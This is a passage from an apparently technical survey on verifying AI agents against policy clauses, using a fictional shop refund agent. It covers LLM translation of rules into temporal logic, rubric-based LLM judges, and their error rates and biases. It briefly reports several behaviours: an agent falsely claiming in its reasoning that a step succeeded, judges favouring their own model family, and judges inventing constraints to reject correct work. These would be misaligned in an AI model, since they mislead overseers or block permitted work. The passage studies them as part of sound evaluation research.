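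Checking the meaning is harder, and there are several partial methods. LTLGuard uses a solver to test whether any run could satisfy all the formulas together. The researchers tried it on "every request must be granted" and "requests will not be granted", which are consistent because a run without requests satisfies both. Adding a third requirement, "some request will be made", creates a contradiction. When the researchers reworded the second requirement as "no request shall be granted", the model mistranslated it as "no request will ever be made". The solver again reported a contradiction, and the conflicting formulas revealed the translation error. The solver would not have caught a wrong formula that was consistent with the others.

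*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) presents Monty, a tool that translates English statements about Java methods into assertions, which are conditions that a program can test while it runs. A language model writes several candidate assertions, and Monty checks them in two ways. The model describes each candidate in English, compares that description with the original statement clause by clause in both directions, and scores the candidate. Monty repeats this comparison eight times and discards candidates whose average score is below 0.6. It also runs each candidate with a fuzzer, a program that generates many test inputs, to see whether the assertion crashes or fails.

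The two methods catch different errors. In one example, the fuzzer found that a candidate crashed when the inserted element was empty. The candidate's English description still scored 1.0 for matching the original, because the description was no more precise than the sentence it came from. For an agent, the equivalent of fuzzing would be running each candidate rule on stored traces, including some that should fail.

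### Well formed but wrong

A parser checks whether a string is a formula, much as a grammar checker accepts "the refund approved the supervisor" as an English sentence. Newcomb and Ochoa give a clear case of a formula that parses and misses the point. The requirement allows manual override except under two special conditions. GPT-5 mini wrote

G((a & !e & !h) -> X p)

where *a* means that an automatic mode is active, *e* and *h* are the two special conditions, *p* means that override is permitted, and "!" means "not". An if–then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Under either special condition, the first part is false, so the formula is true whatever the value of *p*. A system that permits override under a special condition, which is exactly what the requirement forbids, passes the check.

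The same mistake could affect the refund agent. "If a supervisor has approved, the agent may refund" and "the agent may refund only if a supervisor has approved" look alike, but the first doesn't forbid refunds without approval.

Specialists make such mistakes too. Ma and colleagues discuss a requirement for an aircraft with two navigation modules. While both are in use, an angle must be the weighted average of their readings, unless the system switches to one module or the GPS signal returns. They fault GPT-4o for treating the "unless" events as extra preconditions, and give a reference formula in which the average must hold *until* one of those events. But "until" in standard LTL also requires that one of those events eventually happen. If neither event occurred during a flight and the angle was always the correct average, the flight would meet the written requirement but violate the reference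 formula.

The worked example in *ClarifySTL* has a similar problem. It uses signal temporal logic, which adds measured values and time windows in seconds. The system asks the user how far a signal x₂ should decrease and when a 30-second period begins. The user answers 0.5, and that the period begins when another signal, x₁, first exceeds 0.2. The resulting formula is

F[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5)

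The formula measures both time windows from second 0 because neither is nested inside the other. If x₁ first exceeds 0.2 at second 100, the formula still checks x₂ only during seconds 0 to 30. It also checks for a value below 0.5 instead of a decrease of 0.5. The dialogue produced the necessary information, but the final translation lost part of it.

### Two readings of R2

R2 says that a refund over $200 needs a supervisor's approval from the preceding 24 hours. Under reading A, the supervisor must have approved this particular refund. Under reading B, any approval by a supervisor in that period is enough. Reading B would make sense in a shop where a supervisor signs off once a day to let the agent pay out larger sums. For a refund *r* at time *t*, the two readings are:

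A: amount(r) > 200 → ∃a (approval(a) ∧ t − 24h ≤ time(a) < t ∧ order(a) = order(r))

B: amount(r) > 200 → ∃a (approval(a) ∧ t − 24h ≤ time(a) < t)

The original refund run cannot separate them. Its only approval arrived at 09:06, after the refund, so the run fails under both. This trace does separate them:

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 08:30 | Supervisor approves a refund on order 118 |
| 09:02 | Agent verifies the identity of the customer who placed order 204 |
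| 09:05 | Agent refunds $250 on order 204 |

The run fails under A and passes under B. Reading A is stricter, so any run that passes under A also passes under B. The two readings disagree only on runs that contain a recent approval of something else but none of this refund. If the shop means A and a programmer implements B, the oracle will produce false acceptances, and the opposite mistake will produce false rejections.

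LTL can hide the choice completely. Its elementary statements have no internal parts, so both readings can lead to the same formula:

G(large_refund → approved_recently)

The difference is in how the labeller decides whether "approved_recently" is true, so a parser or solver given only the formula cannot detect it. Someone has to read the labeller's definition or try a trace like the one above.

### Asking the author

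A separating trace also provides a question that people at the shop can answer without reading logic, such as "A supervisor approved another customer's refund at 08:30. Was the agent allowed to refund $250 at 09:05?" Monty's last step similarly takes the best candidate that held in all the fuzzer's tests and the best that failed some, finds a case where they disagree, and asks the user for the right verdict.

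The question arises only if the model has produced both readings, and Monty rarely needed it. On the main set of 416 tasks, Liu and colleagues list nine such cases for each of two models, and the procedure picked a correct assertion in all nine for one model and in seven for the other. A program with access to the correct assertion played the user, whereas a shop manager may be unsure or give a different answer next week.

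ClarifySTL generates its questions in words, using one detector for vagueness and another for ambiguity. To locate an ambiguity, the system generates several formulas for the same sentence, translates them back into English and generates questions about the differences. Fang and colleagues recruited ten people with at least three years' experience of writing such formulas to answer the questions. For defective requirements, the final formula was right in 91.5% to 98.4% of cases, depending on the benchmark and the kind of defect. With general-purpose models that generated their own questions, it was right in 58% to 82% of cases.

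Dialogue sometimes made the formulas less accurate. Fang and colleagues also measured how often the generated and reference formulas gave the same verdict on sampled signals. With dialogue, Claude Sonnet 4's agreement rate rose from 58.4% to 63.2% on one benchmark but fell from 71.3% to 69.5% on another. The other four general-purpose models also improved on the first benchmark and got worse on the second. Apparently, poorly aimed questions can lead to worse formulas than direct translation.

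ClarifySTL scored 82.7% and 84.9% on this measure, the best results on both benchmarks. But its detectors were trained on defects that GPT-4o created by deleting or blurring parts of complete requirements, so they are suited to finding a missing number or an unclear pronoun. If a shop forgets to mention customers who refuse all messages, its requirement can still be a complete sentence, and nothing in this training would lead a detector to flag the omission.

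Results from an earlier tool, nl2spec, also support asking. In the results Andresel and colleagues reproduce for 36 hard sentences, the tool's first translations with the Codex model were right 44.4% of the time, and 86.1% after users had corrected individual parts. LTLGuard could keep such answers for reuse. When the researchers changed the formula attached to a stored example, the model applied the new reading to similar sentences. The shop could record once that approvals always refer to a particular refund, and the model would probably apply that reading to later clauses about approvals. If the first answer was wrong, the later translations would repeat the error.

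### How often translations are right

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that language models produce well-formed output more than 90% of the time, but that on one planning benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of it has the right meaning. The 90% figure comes mainly from work on temporal logic, and the benchmark figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, July 2024).

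Planetarium tests whether a model can describe the start and goal of a puzzle in PDDL, a language for automated planning. The puzzles involve stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms or painting floor tiles. GPT-4o scored 24.8% without extra training, and Gemma 2 27B scored 34.2% after training on the task. This range comes from only two results, both from 2024 models.

A parser could read 96.1% of GPT-4o's descriptions, and a planner could find a plan for 94.4%, but most of the plans were for a different puzzle from the one in the text. Many errors arose because the models added object types that the supplied puzzle definition didn't use, and accuracy rose substantially when the researchers ignored these additions. The benchmark covers starting points and goals, not rules about what an agent may do and in which order, so it offers little evidence about clauses like R2. It is also limited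 as a test of planning. *PDDLCoder* (2026) points out that Planetarium supplies a fixed definition of each puzzle, whereas *PDDLCoder*'s own benchmark makes the model work out much of that definition.

Results on temporal rules are better, but still not good enough for an oracle that runs unattended. Ma and colleagues collected 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. GPT-4o, prompted directly, translated 49 of them (44%) correctly. Ma and colleagues report 88.4% accuracy for REQ2LTL on real aerospace requirements, which would be 99 of the 112 if the set was the same. GPT-4o found nearly all the elementary statements in these requirements, so most of its errors must have come from combining them. REQ2LTL uses fixed rules for that step.

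The tests of LTLGuard show that better form and better meaning can have different causes. Andresel and colleagues switched parts of the tool on and off and translated 70 requirements with each version. The results for the largest and smallest of their four models were:

| Version | Qwen2.5 14B: well formed | Qwen2.5 14B: right meaning | Phi-3 Mini 4B: well formed | Phi-3 Mini 4B: right meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
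| Model alone | 95.7% | 68.5% | 47.1% | 24.2% |
| Grammar in prompt, SynCode | 97.1% | 50.0% | 55.7% | 15.7% |
| Grammar in prompt, SynCode, similar examples | 95.7% | 75.7% | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| SynCode, similar examples, parser feedback | 97.1% | 78.6% | 91.4% | 64.2% |
| All parts | 98.5% | 74.2% | 92.8% | 35.7% |

The similar examples produced most of the gain in formulas with the right meaning. Adding the grammar and SynCode made slightly more formulas well-formed, but fewer had the right meaning. For the smaller model, including the grammar in the prompt raised the share of well-formed formulas by about one percentage point and nearly halved the share with the right meaning. For both models, the full system produced the most well-formed formulas but not the most with the right meaning, so the number of syntax errors would have been a poor basis for choosing a version.

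The examples also make the method seem to generalize better than it does. In a second test, 15 of the 36 hard sentences had the same structure as a stored example. When the researchers removed those examples, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 50.0%. It rose to 63.9% when they also accepted plausible readings that differed from the reference, so some of the errors were reasonable answers to ambiguous sentences.

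Newcomb and Ochoa used larger and more recent models and collected five formulas per model for each requirement, 450 in all. Accuracy ranged from 63% for GPT-5 mini to 83% for GPT-5.2. The requirements' difficulty ratings predicted accuracy poorly. All the formulas for one "hard" requirement, about retrying a failed connection, were correct, but only 17% were correct for the override requirement, which was rated "medium". Only two of the recorded errors concerned syntax. Another 32 were missing parts, 29 were badly formulated elementary statements, and 23 were formulas that could be true even when the requirement was violated.

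Accuracy was higher on the Java assertions, which are shorter and mostly describe one operation. On a subset of 96 tasks, GPT-5.5's first answer was right 88.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8's 90.6%. Of the answers that Monty returned rather than withheld, 95.6% and 92.6% were right, respectively.

For weaker models, much of Monty's benefit comes from holding answers back. With Qwen2.5-Coder on the main set, 91.6% of the answers Monty returned were right, compared with 75.0% of first answers. But the number of right answers rose only from 312 to 315, and Monty left about 70 of the 416 tasks unanswered. Holding answers back is still useful, because a person can write a missing rule but wouldn't know to look for a wrong one.

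The more clauses a specification has, the more likely it is that at least one will be translated wrongly. If errors were independent, five formulas that each had an 83% chance of being right would all be right about 39% of the time. At 95.6% each, all five would be right about 80% of the time. But models tend to fail on the same requirements, so the true figure depends heavily on which clauses the specification contains.

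### False assurance

The best argument for formalisation is that it forces people to make decisions they could postpone when writing prose. R2 has two readings, which a manager can miss for years. A programmer formalising it has to choose one by writing or omitting "order(a) = order(r)", at least if the approval log lists order numbers. Once clauses are formal, a solver can also search for contradictions between them, and two runs with the same events get the same verdict.

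Dantas and colleagues stress that a checker with a wrong formula can return "no violation found" for an unsafe plan. Improving the checker won't help, because the error is in the formula. The verdict also looks as exact as a correct one. People who know that a written requirement is vague may recheck a doubtful case, but they have little reason to do so when a program has passed it.

Liu and colleagues found a tendency that could make this worse. They had models translate 66 statements that were deliberately wrong about the program into assertions. A correct assertion expresses what the author wrote, even when the program does something else. Of the assertions that Monty returned, 61.3% were correct with GPT-oss and only 22.7% with Qwen2.5-Coder. The researchers suspect a bias towards assertions that look valid. If a model translating R2 could see how the agent behaves, a similar bias might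 lead it to write a rule that the agent already satisfies. Sixty-six statements about Java classes are thin evidence for that, but it is worth testing for because a rule adapted to the agent's mistakes would not catch them.

A simple precaution is to test every formula on at least one trace that it must reject. A single trace with an override under a special condition would have exposed the error in GPT-5 mini's formula. For R2, the shop could keep three traces: a refund with a proper approval, a refund with none, and the separating trace with an approval for order 118. Such traces don't prove that a formula is right, since they cover only the mistakes that somebody thought of. But they let the person who wrote the clause check the rule without reading it, and they can be rerun whenever the formula or the labeller changes.

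### Which of the five clauses can become rules

R1 can become a rule once the shop defines its elementary statement. The labeller should look for a result from the identity service, not the agent's claim that it checked. The shop also has to decide whether a verification on Monday covers a refund on Friday.

R2 can become a rule once the shop chooses between readings A and B. Under reading A, the approval log must record which refund each approval was for. If supervisors approve refunds in informal chat messages, the labeller may have to guess even if the formula is exact.

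R3's deadline is easy to formalise. The shop could have the agent send confirmations from a fixed template. The labeller would then only need to check the template's number and the amount, instead of judging the text of each confirmation.

R4 can be formalised in part. A program can check whether the records the agent opened belong to the customer it was serving, and search outgoing messages for other customers' email addresses and order numbers. It would miss a message such as "the woman who ordered just before you lives on your street", which reveals personal data without containing any identifier.

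Turning R5 into a rule that a program can check would change what it requires. The shop could list the hardships that count and the exceptions each one allows, and a program could check that list. But that would be a new policy, under which the shop would turn away a customer whose hardship wasn't listed. Courtesy can't be checked even this way, because an agent can use every polite phrase on a list and still be rude. Both halves of R5 therefore stay in prose, and a person or a language model judges them.

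## Judging clauses that stay informal with rubrics and language models

A supervisor could read a conversation and decide whether the agent complied with R5, the clause on courtesy and hardship, but supervisors at a busy shop can't read every conversation. The usual substitute is a language-model judge, which receives the clause and a record of the run. The judge makes mistakes, so the shop needs to know how often it wrongly passes or wrongly fails a run.

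### What the judge reads

Whoever sets up the judge first has to decide which parts of the trace to include in its prompt. Huo and colleagues divide each step of a trace into the agent's reasoning, the action it proposes, the action it carries out, and the environment's response.

A judge is useless if its prompt leaves out too much of the run, but it may still flag many faulty runs. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk. Four kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter model given only the request and the final reply still flagged 34% to 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the kind of fault. It must have flagged the original correct runs just as often, because its input was the same for both. Mohammadi therefore measures "paired discrimination", the flag rate on the faulty runs minus the flag rate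 on the correct ones. Here it was zero. When instructed to check each step, the same model flagged every fault of these four kinds and none of 100 correct runs. But the planted faults had definite answers, so a model judging courtesy will probably do worse.

Giving a judge more evidence doesn't always make it more accurate. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) tested 12 judges on web-agent runs that experts had labelled as successes or failures. When a GPT-4o mini judge saw a screenshot of the final page, 64.5% of the runs it passed were real successes. Adding a text outline of the page lowered this to 62.1%. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect with phone agents. At about the same cost, a GPT-5-mini judge assessed 91.2% of runs correctly with 16 fairly sharp screenshots and 86.6% with 192 blurry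 ones.

An agent's reasoning can mislead a judge. In one run that Lù and colleagues describe, an agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter, then wrote in its reasoning that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run. Wang and colleagues, however, found that including the reasoning made the GPT-5-mini judge slightly more accurate. A judge of R5 could use the agent's reasoning to find the relevant messages, but should base its verdict on the messages themselves.

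### A rubric for R5

A rubric is a written list of criteria that the judge applies one by one. A good criterion concerns something a reader could point to in the run, so "Was the agent courteous?" has to be split into several narrower questions.

Suppose the refund run contained the following messages, which are again fictional. At 09:00 the customer mentions that her rent is due at noon and asks how soon she will have the money. At 09:03 the agent replies that a supervisor has to approve the refund, and adds, "Next time, please read our returns page before ordering." The confirmation at 09:18 tells her that the money will arrive within the hour. A judge with a six-item rubric might return this:

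| Item | Verdict | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C1. The agent answers every question the customer asks | Pass | 09:18 message gives an arrival time |
| C2. No message blames or belittles the customer | Fail | "Next time, please read our returns page" |
| C3. The agent gives a reason for any delay | Pass | 09:03 message mentions the approval |
| H1. The customer mentions a hardship | Yes | Rent due at noon |
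| H2. The agent speeds up the refund, offers an exception or tells a supervisor about the hardship | Pass | Refund at 09:05, before the approval |
| H3. Any exception is one that the shop allows | Undecided | No rule or past case on early refunds |

The shop also has to write down how the items combine. Here C1 to C3 must all pass, and H2 and H3 count only if H1 is true. R5 fails because of C2. If the agent had left out the remark about the returns page, R5 would be undecided because of H3. A better judge couldn't change that, because the shop hasn't decided whether hardship can excuse an early refund.

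Requiring a quotation for each verdict makes the judge easier to check, because an ordinary program can confirm that the quoted words occur in the trace. But the judge can still draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate quotation. H2 passes here even if the agent refunded early by mistake, since the messages don't show why it did so.

Some judges return a score instead. One design that Lù and colleagues tested rates a run from 1 to 5 and counts 4 or more as a success. Each score level needs a description. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues note in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) that models often give inconsistent numbers when asked for them directly. They had a model first describe possible answers to a request, from 0 (strongly against a certain value) to 6 (strongly in favour of it), and then match each actual answer to the nearest description.

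A designer can also combine several verdicts on the same item. *AgentLTL* (2026) samples its judge five times and takes the majority verdict. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses two judges and keeps the lower score, so an item scores high only if both judges rate it highly. Keeping the lower score reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections.

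### Supplying past cases

A rubric can't list every hardship, but the shop's supervisors have probably decided many such cases already, and a judge can use those decisions as examples. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAuditor*, describe a system that does this for verdicts on whether an agent acted safely:

1. A language model reads each stored run and notes its setting, the type of risk and how the agent behaved. A second model converts the run and the notes into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar texts.
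2. A program groups similar runs and picks the most typical run from each group, which yields about a tenth of the collection. People have already labelled these runs safe or unsafe, and the language model writes out reasoning that leads to each label.
3. For a new run, the program finds the eight stored runs with the most similar content. It then ranks those eight by setting, risk and behaviour, and keeps the top three.
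4. The judge receives the three cases with their reasoning, followed by the new run.

Luo and colleagues tested this with ten general-purpose models, and it improved all of them. On the R-Judge benchmark, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's accuracy rose from 81.2% to 96.1%, about the same as the average for a single human annotator (95.7%).

The choice of cases mattered a great deal. Accuracy was only 82.8% with three random cases and 72.0% with all the stored cases at once. With three similar cases but no written reasoning, it was 83.3%. The setting was favourable because the stored cases and the new runs came from the same dataset. A shop that meets a new kind of hardship will have no close match in its collection. Luo and colleagues also report that the improvement shrinks when the stored labels are wrong.

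For H3, the shop could store one case where a supervisor allowed an early refund to a customer facing eviction and another where a supervisor refused one to a customer who wanted the money for concert tickets. A case where rent is due at noon is more like the first than the second, so the judge would have some basis for a verdict.

### Agreement with people

To evaluate a judge, researchers usually compare its verdicts with human labels. Raw agreement can be misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

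κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's κ is 1 when two judges agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as their pass rates predict by chance. AgentLTL compared a language-model judge with a formal rule on whether the trace supported an agent's answer. They agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 runs, but κ was only 0.09. The rule accepted 20.9% of answers and the judge 6.4%, so by chance alone they would have agreed on 0.209 × 0.064 + 0.791 × 0.936, or about 75% of runs.

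Judges can also be compared with how often human experts agree with each other. Lù and colleagues had a second expert label some of their 1,302 runs, and the two experts agreed on 89.3% of those. No judge was nearly as reliable. Only 69.8% of the runs passed by the best judge, which was based on GPT-4o, were successes. Passing failed runs inflated the agents' results. On one set of tasks, an agent's success rate was 33.3% according to experts and 52.6% according to a GPT-4o judge.

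Wang and colleagues report better results on 931 runs by phone agents. Pairs of annotators agreed on 88.4% of runs, and the best judge, based on Gemini 3 Flash, matched the final human label on 90.9%. These figures don't show that the judge was better than a person, because the annotators settled their disagreements by discussion before the comparison. The higher figures may reflect newer models, easier tasks or the different measure. The choice of model clearly matters, since one judge design judged 80.1% of runs correctly with Qwen2.5-VL and 90.6% with GPT-5-mini.

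The newest or largest model isn't always the best judge. In *ASTRAL*, Ugarte, Valle and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-3.5 detected unsafe replies more accurately than either GPT-4 or a model built for the purpose. *iOSWorld* (2026) compared several judges with human labels on 128 runs by a phone agent. Larger judges agreed with the human labels no better than smaller ones, and GPT-5.4 did worse because it rejected too many runs.

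Judges do best on concrete items. *iPrefBench* (2026) tests phone agents on tasks that depend on a user's preferences. On 100 runs, its judge matched the human label on 95.7% of rubric items (κ = 0.89). Only one person labelled each run, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed.

Agreement tends to fall when the question calls for more interpretation. The study of circuit explainers used judges to assess agents that explain how parts of a neural network work. Judge and human labels agreed well on the agents' final output (κ = 0.75 and 0.86 on two measures), but less well on whether their plans for validating an explanation were sound (κ = 0.48). The human annotators also agreed less with each other about the plans. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), a model and a person labelled what an agent was doing at each step, such as planning or reasoning. For four of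 these categories, κ ranged from 0.11 to 0.43, but these figures are rough because they come from only 56 steps in eight runs.

*GroupTravelBench* (2026) is perhaps closer to courtesy, since its judge rates how an agent handles preferences and conflicts within a group of travellers. On a scale from 1 to 5, the judge's scores differed from individual annotators' scores by 0.77 on average. The annotators' scores differed by 0.62 from the median of the three scores for each run. The second figure slightly understates the annotators' disagreement, because each person's score helps determine that median. The judge may therefore have been about as close to the annotators as they were to one another.

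A shop that runs such a comparison should control what its supervisors see. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts labelled 100 runs using the same information as the judge, without knowing its verdicts. This design tests whether the judge reaches the same verdicts as people given the same evidence, but not whether that evidence was sufficient. A supervisor who could also look up the customer's earlier complaints might reach a different verdict.

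### Length, order and wording

Judges do worse on long runs. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) measured how well various models label each step of a run as right or wrong and find the first error. On the longest quarter of runs in each dataset, accuracy fell by 4 to 13 percentage points for individual steps and by 11 to 22 for finding the first error. But accuracy held fairly steady for a version of Gemini that reasons at length before answering.

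A judge is also more likely to miss one bad action in a long run that otherwise succeeds. *AgentHorizon* (2026), a study of judges on long computer tasks, describes judges that confirm that the requested output exists but overlook an action that makes the run unacceptable. A judge could miss the remark about the returns page in the same way. Judging each of the agent's messages separately for C2 would shorten the input, but the judge would then miss rudeness that emerges only over several messages. Temporal logic is better suited to checking requirements on the order of events over many steps.

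When a judge compares two runs, such as one from the old version of the refund agent and one from the new, their order can affect which one it prefers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work in which swapping two answers changed the judge's preference. The remedy is to run the comparison twice, reversing the order the second time, and to treat contradictory results as a tie. *BabelJudge* (2026) proposes a similar test for length, which adds redundant repeated steps to a correct run and checks whether the judge prefers the padded version.

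Small changes to the instructions can make a judge stricter or more lenient. When Luo and colleagues told Gemini to reason step by step but gave it no past cases, its accuracy fell from 81.2% to 77.8%, apparently because it focused too much on improbable risks. AgentProcessBench reports a similar error, in which models over-interpret a rule or invent constraints and then reject correct steps. Telling the shop's judge to "look carefully for any sign of discourtesy" might have the same effect. Rerunning the judge on a set of labelled conversations after every change to the prompt would show whether it had become stricter or more lenient.

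### Judges that favour their own family

If a judge gives high marks to agents built on its own model, the judge may be biased or the agents may really be better. Researchers can find out which by testing on tasks with known answers, or by comparing several judges on the same output.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested language-model judges on rubric items that a program can verify, such as formatting instructions. When an answer failed an item, some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly mark the item as passed if they had written the answer. On a medical benchmark with more subjective items, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Using a panel of several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

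Hiding which model wrote an answer does little to stop a judge from favoring its own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared each judge's ranking of its own medical answers with other judges' rankings of the same answers. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the others did, and hiding the models' names reduced this bias by only about 8%. The judges apparently prefer text that resembles what they would write, whether or not the author is named.

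Those two studies concern single answers, but *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) found the same pattern with agents that handle customer complaints, a job close to the refund agent's. Each of the four judges favoured agents from its own model family most, and GPT-5 showed the weakest preference.

The effect doesn't always change the conclusion. *WorldBench* (2026) used three judges to assess agent-written emails and notes. The judges agreed on 94.1% of items and ranked the agents in the same order as the human labels did. Still, it is easy to choose a judge from a different model family than the agent's, as AgentLTL did.

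### Specifications that AI companies publish

The largest experiments with prose clauses use documents that AI companies wrote for their own models. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave, from firm safety limits to traits such as empathy. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a list of principles that it calls a constitution. Both documents contain many clauses like R5.

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models against the Model Spec of April 2025, Anthropic's constitution of May 2023 and a set of Google rules for an earlier chatbot, Sparrow. They divided the documents into 118 statements and had GPT-4.1 write requests to test each one, keeping 20 per statement. A judge then received the statement as its rubric, with examples of compliant and non-compliant replies, and returned true or false with an explanation. The judge assessed single replies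 rather than agents' traces, so the results show more about how judges interpret clauses than about how they assess long runs.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that a company's model should at least satisfy the company's specification when judged by that company's own model. By this measure, Anthropic's model complied in 81.6% of cases, OpenAI's in 75.9% and Google's in 64%. These figures can't be used to rank the companies, because each model was judged against a different specification. Judges could have inflated the figures by favoring their own company's model, but averaging over judges from all three companies gave similar results.

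Verdicts can depend heavily on how a clause is worded. Under one clause of the Model Spec, models should try to prevent imminent harm, but should also offer only generic advice and disclaim expertise. In a test case where someone needed CPR, models explained how to perform it, and the judges marked them as non-compliant. Ahmed and colleagues consider these verdicts too literal, since CPR would prevent the harm. However, the verdicts have some basis in the text, because the clause doesn't rank the two instructions.

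Zhang and colleagues looked for such conflicts systematically. They took pairs from a list of over 3,000 values and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. Twelve models then answered the requests. The researchers measured disagreement on each request as the spread of the models' scores on the scale from 0 to 6, using whichever of the two values had the larger spread.

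They then had Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the full Model Spec. If the majority vote went against all five answers, the researchers suspected a fault in the specification. This happened for 0.7% of requests on which the OpenAI models answered alike and for 9.7% of those on which they differed most. If five very different answers all break the rules, there may be no compliant answer. For example, if a request has both legitimate and dangerous uses, refusing it conflicts with the instruction to assume good intentions, and fulfilling it conflicts with the safety rules. But all five models could also fail on a difficult request that has a compliant answer, so a high failure rate alone doesn't prove that two clauses conflict.

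The judges often disagreed. Claude flagged 48.1% of 5,000 answers, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of κ for more than two judges, was 0.42. The rule for combining their flags therefore had a large effect. If one flag had been enough to count an answer as non-compliant, the 9.7% above would have been 49.4%.

Zhang and colleagues read the judges' explanations and concluded that most disagreements came from different readings of the Model Spec rather than oversights. In one case, a parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. The judges applied different but plausible readings of a rule about factual accuracy. o3 passed the answer because nothing in it was false, while Claude failed it because omitting established theories made it inaccurate.

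### Is the judge wrong, or is the clause unclear?

A disagreement between a judge and a human label can mean that the judge made a mistake or that the clause has more than one reasonable reading. To find out which, the shop could have several supervisors judge the same runs independently. Suppose a customer's question went unanswered and every supervisor marks C1 as failed, but the judge marks it as passed. Then the judge is wrong, and a different model or prompt might fix it. C2 is less clear. One supervisor may think the remark about the returns page blames the customer while another thinks it is useful advice, and no judge can agree with both.

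A judge that always gives the same verdict on such a remark may look reliable, but it is only applying the same reading each time, and sampling it again wouldn't reveal the other one. A second judge from another company might, which is why Zhang and colleagues use disagreement among judges to find passages that need clearer definitions or more examples. If the supervisors agree after the shop adds to C2 that unrequested advice about avoiding a mistake counts as blame, then the wording caused their disagreement.

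Many benchmarks hide this difference. Lù and colleagues and Wang and colleagues had annotators discuss disputed runs until they agreed, so the final labels don't show which runs were disputed. Luo and colleagues instead marked ambiguous runs and labelled them twice, once by a strict standard and once by a lenient one. The choice of standard changed which judge looked better:

| Judge, without past cases | Accuracy, strict labels | Accuracy, lenient labels |
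| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.5% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.2% | 90.0% |

With past cases labelled by the matching standard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to 92.0% on the strict labels and 86.0% on the lenient ones, and GPT-4.1 rose to 86.5% and 93.8%. Some of the original errors therefore probably occurred because the judge applied a different standard from the annotators.

### Correcting a measured violation rate

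Once the shop has settled on a reading of R5, it can estimate the agent's true violation rate even though the judge makes mistakes. It needs the judge's sensitivity (the share of violating runs it flags) and specificity (the share of compliant runs it passes), which supervisors can measure by labelling a sample of runs. The sample has to include runs the judge passed, because any violations it missed are among them.

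The flagged runs consist of violations that the judge caught and compliant runs that it flagged by mistake:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and flags 10% of runs. The estimated violation rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.85, or about 5.9%. In 1,000 runs, that means about 59 violations, of which the judge flags 53. It also flags 47 of the 941 compliant runs, for a total of 100 flags. The formula corrects only the overall rate and can't identify which flags are false alarms, and false alarms make up a larger share of flags as violations become rarer.

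The denominator is Mohammadi's paired discrimination, the flag rate on violating runs minus the flag rate on compliant ones. If it is zero, as it was for the judge that saw only the final reply, the flagged rate carries no information about violations and the formula divides by zero. If it is small, slight errors in the inputs cause large errors in the estimate. This fits a result from Wang and colleagues, who tested 30 combinations of judge design and model. Balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) best predicted how closely a judge's success rates matched the human ones, while precision (the share of passed runs that were successes) had almost no predictive value.

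The formula assumes that the shop knows both rates exactly. When violations are rare, specificity matters most. If the judge flags 10% of runs, the estimates are:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Estimated true rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 5.9% |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 6.7% |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 8.0% |
| 0.90 | 0.93 | 3.6% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0% |

If supervisors labelled 100 compliant runs and the judge passed 95 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its specificity would extend from about 0.89 to 0.98. The estimated violation rate could then be anything from zero to about 9%. At a specificity of 0.89, the formula gives a negative number, so false alarms alone could account for all the flags.

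It also assumes that each rate is the same in the labelled sample as in the runs the shop wants to measure. If supervisors label mostly short conversations, the rates may not hold for long ones. The rates may also change if the shop updates its agent, particularly if it has trained the new version to satisfy the judge.

Comparisons between agents have the same weakness. Suppose a judge misses 40% of violations by most agents but 60% of those by agents from its own family, which is the 50% increase that Pombal and colleagues found in some cases. Two agents each violate R5 in 10% of runs, but only the second is from the judge's family. If the judge's specificity is 0.95 for both, it flags 10.5% of the first agent's runs and 8.5% of the second's. If the shop assumes a sensitivity of 0.60 for both, it will estimate violation rates of 10% for the first and about 6.4% for the second. To avoid this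 error, it would have to measure the judge's sensitivity separately for each agent.

Finally, the formula assumes that the supervisors' labels are right. If the supervisors read H3 in two different ways, the judge has a different sensitivity and specificity under each reading, and the shop will get two violation rates. It can report both, but their average wouldn't describe compliance with either reading.

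## Judging results with end states and tests

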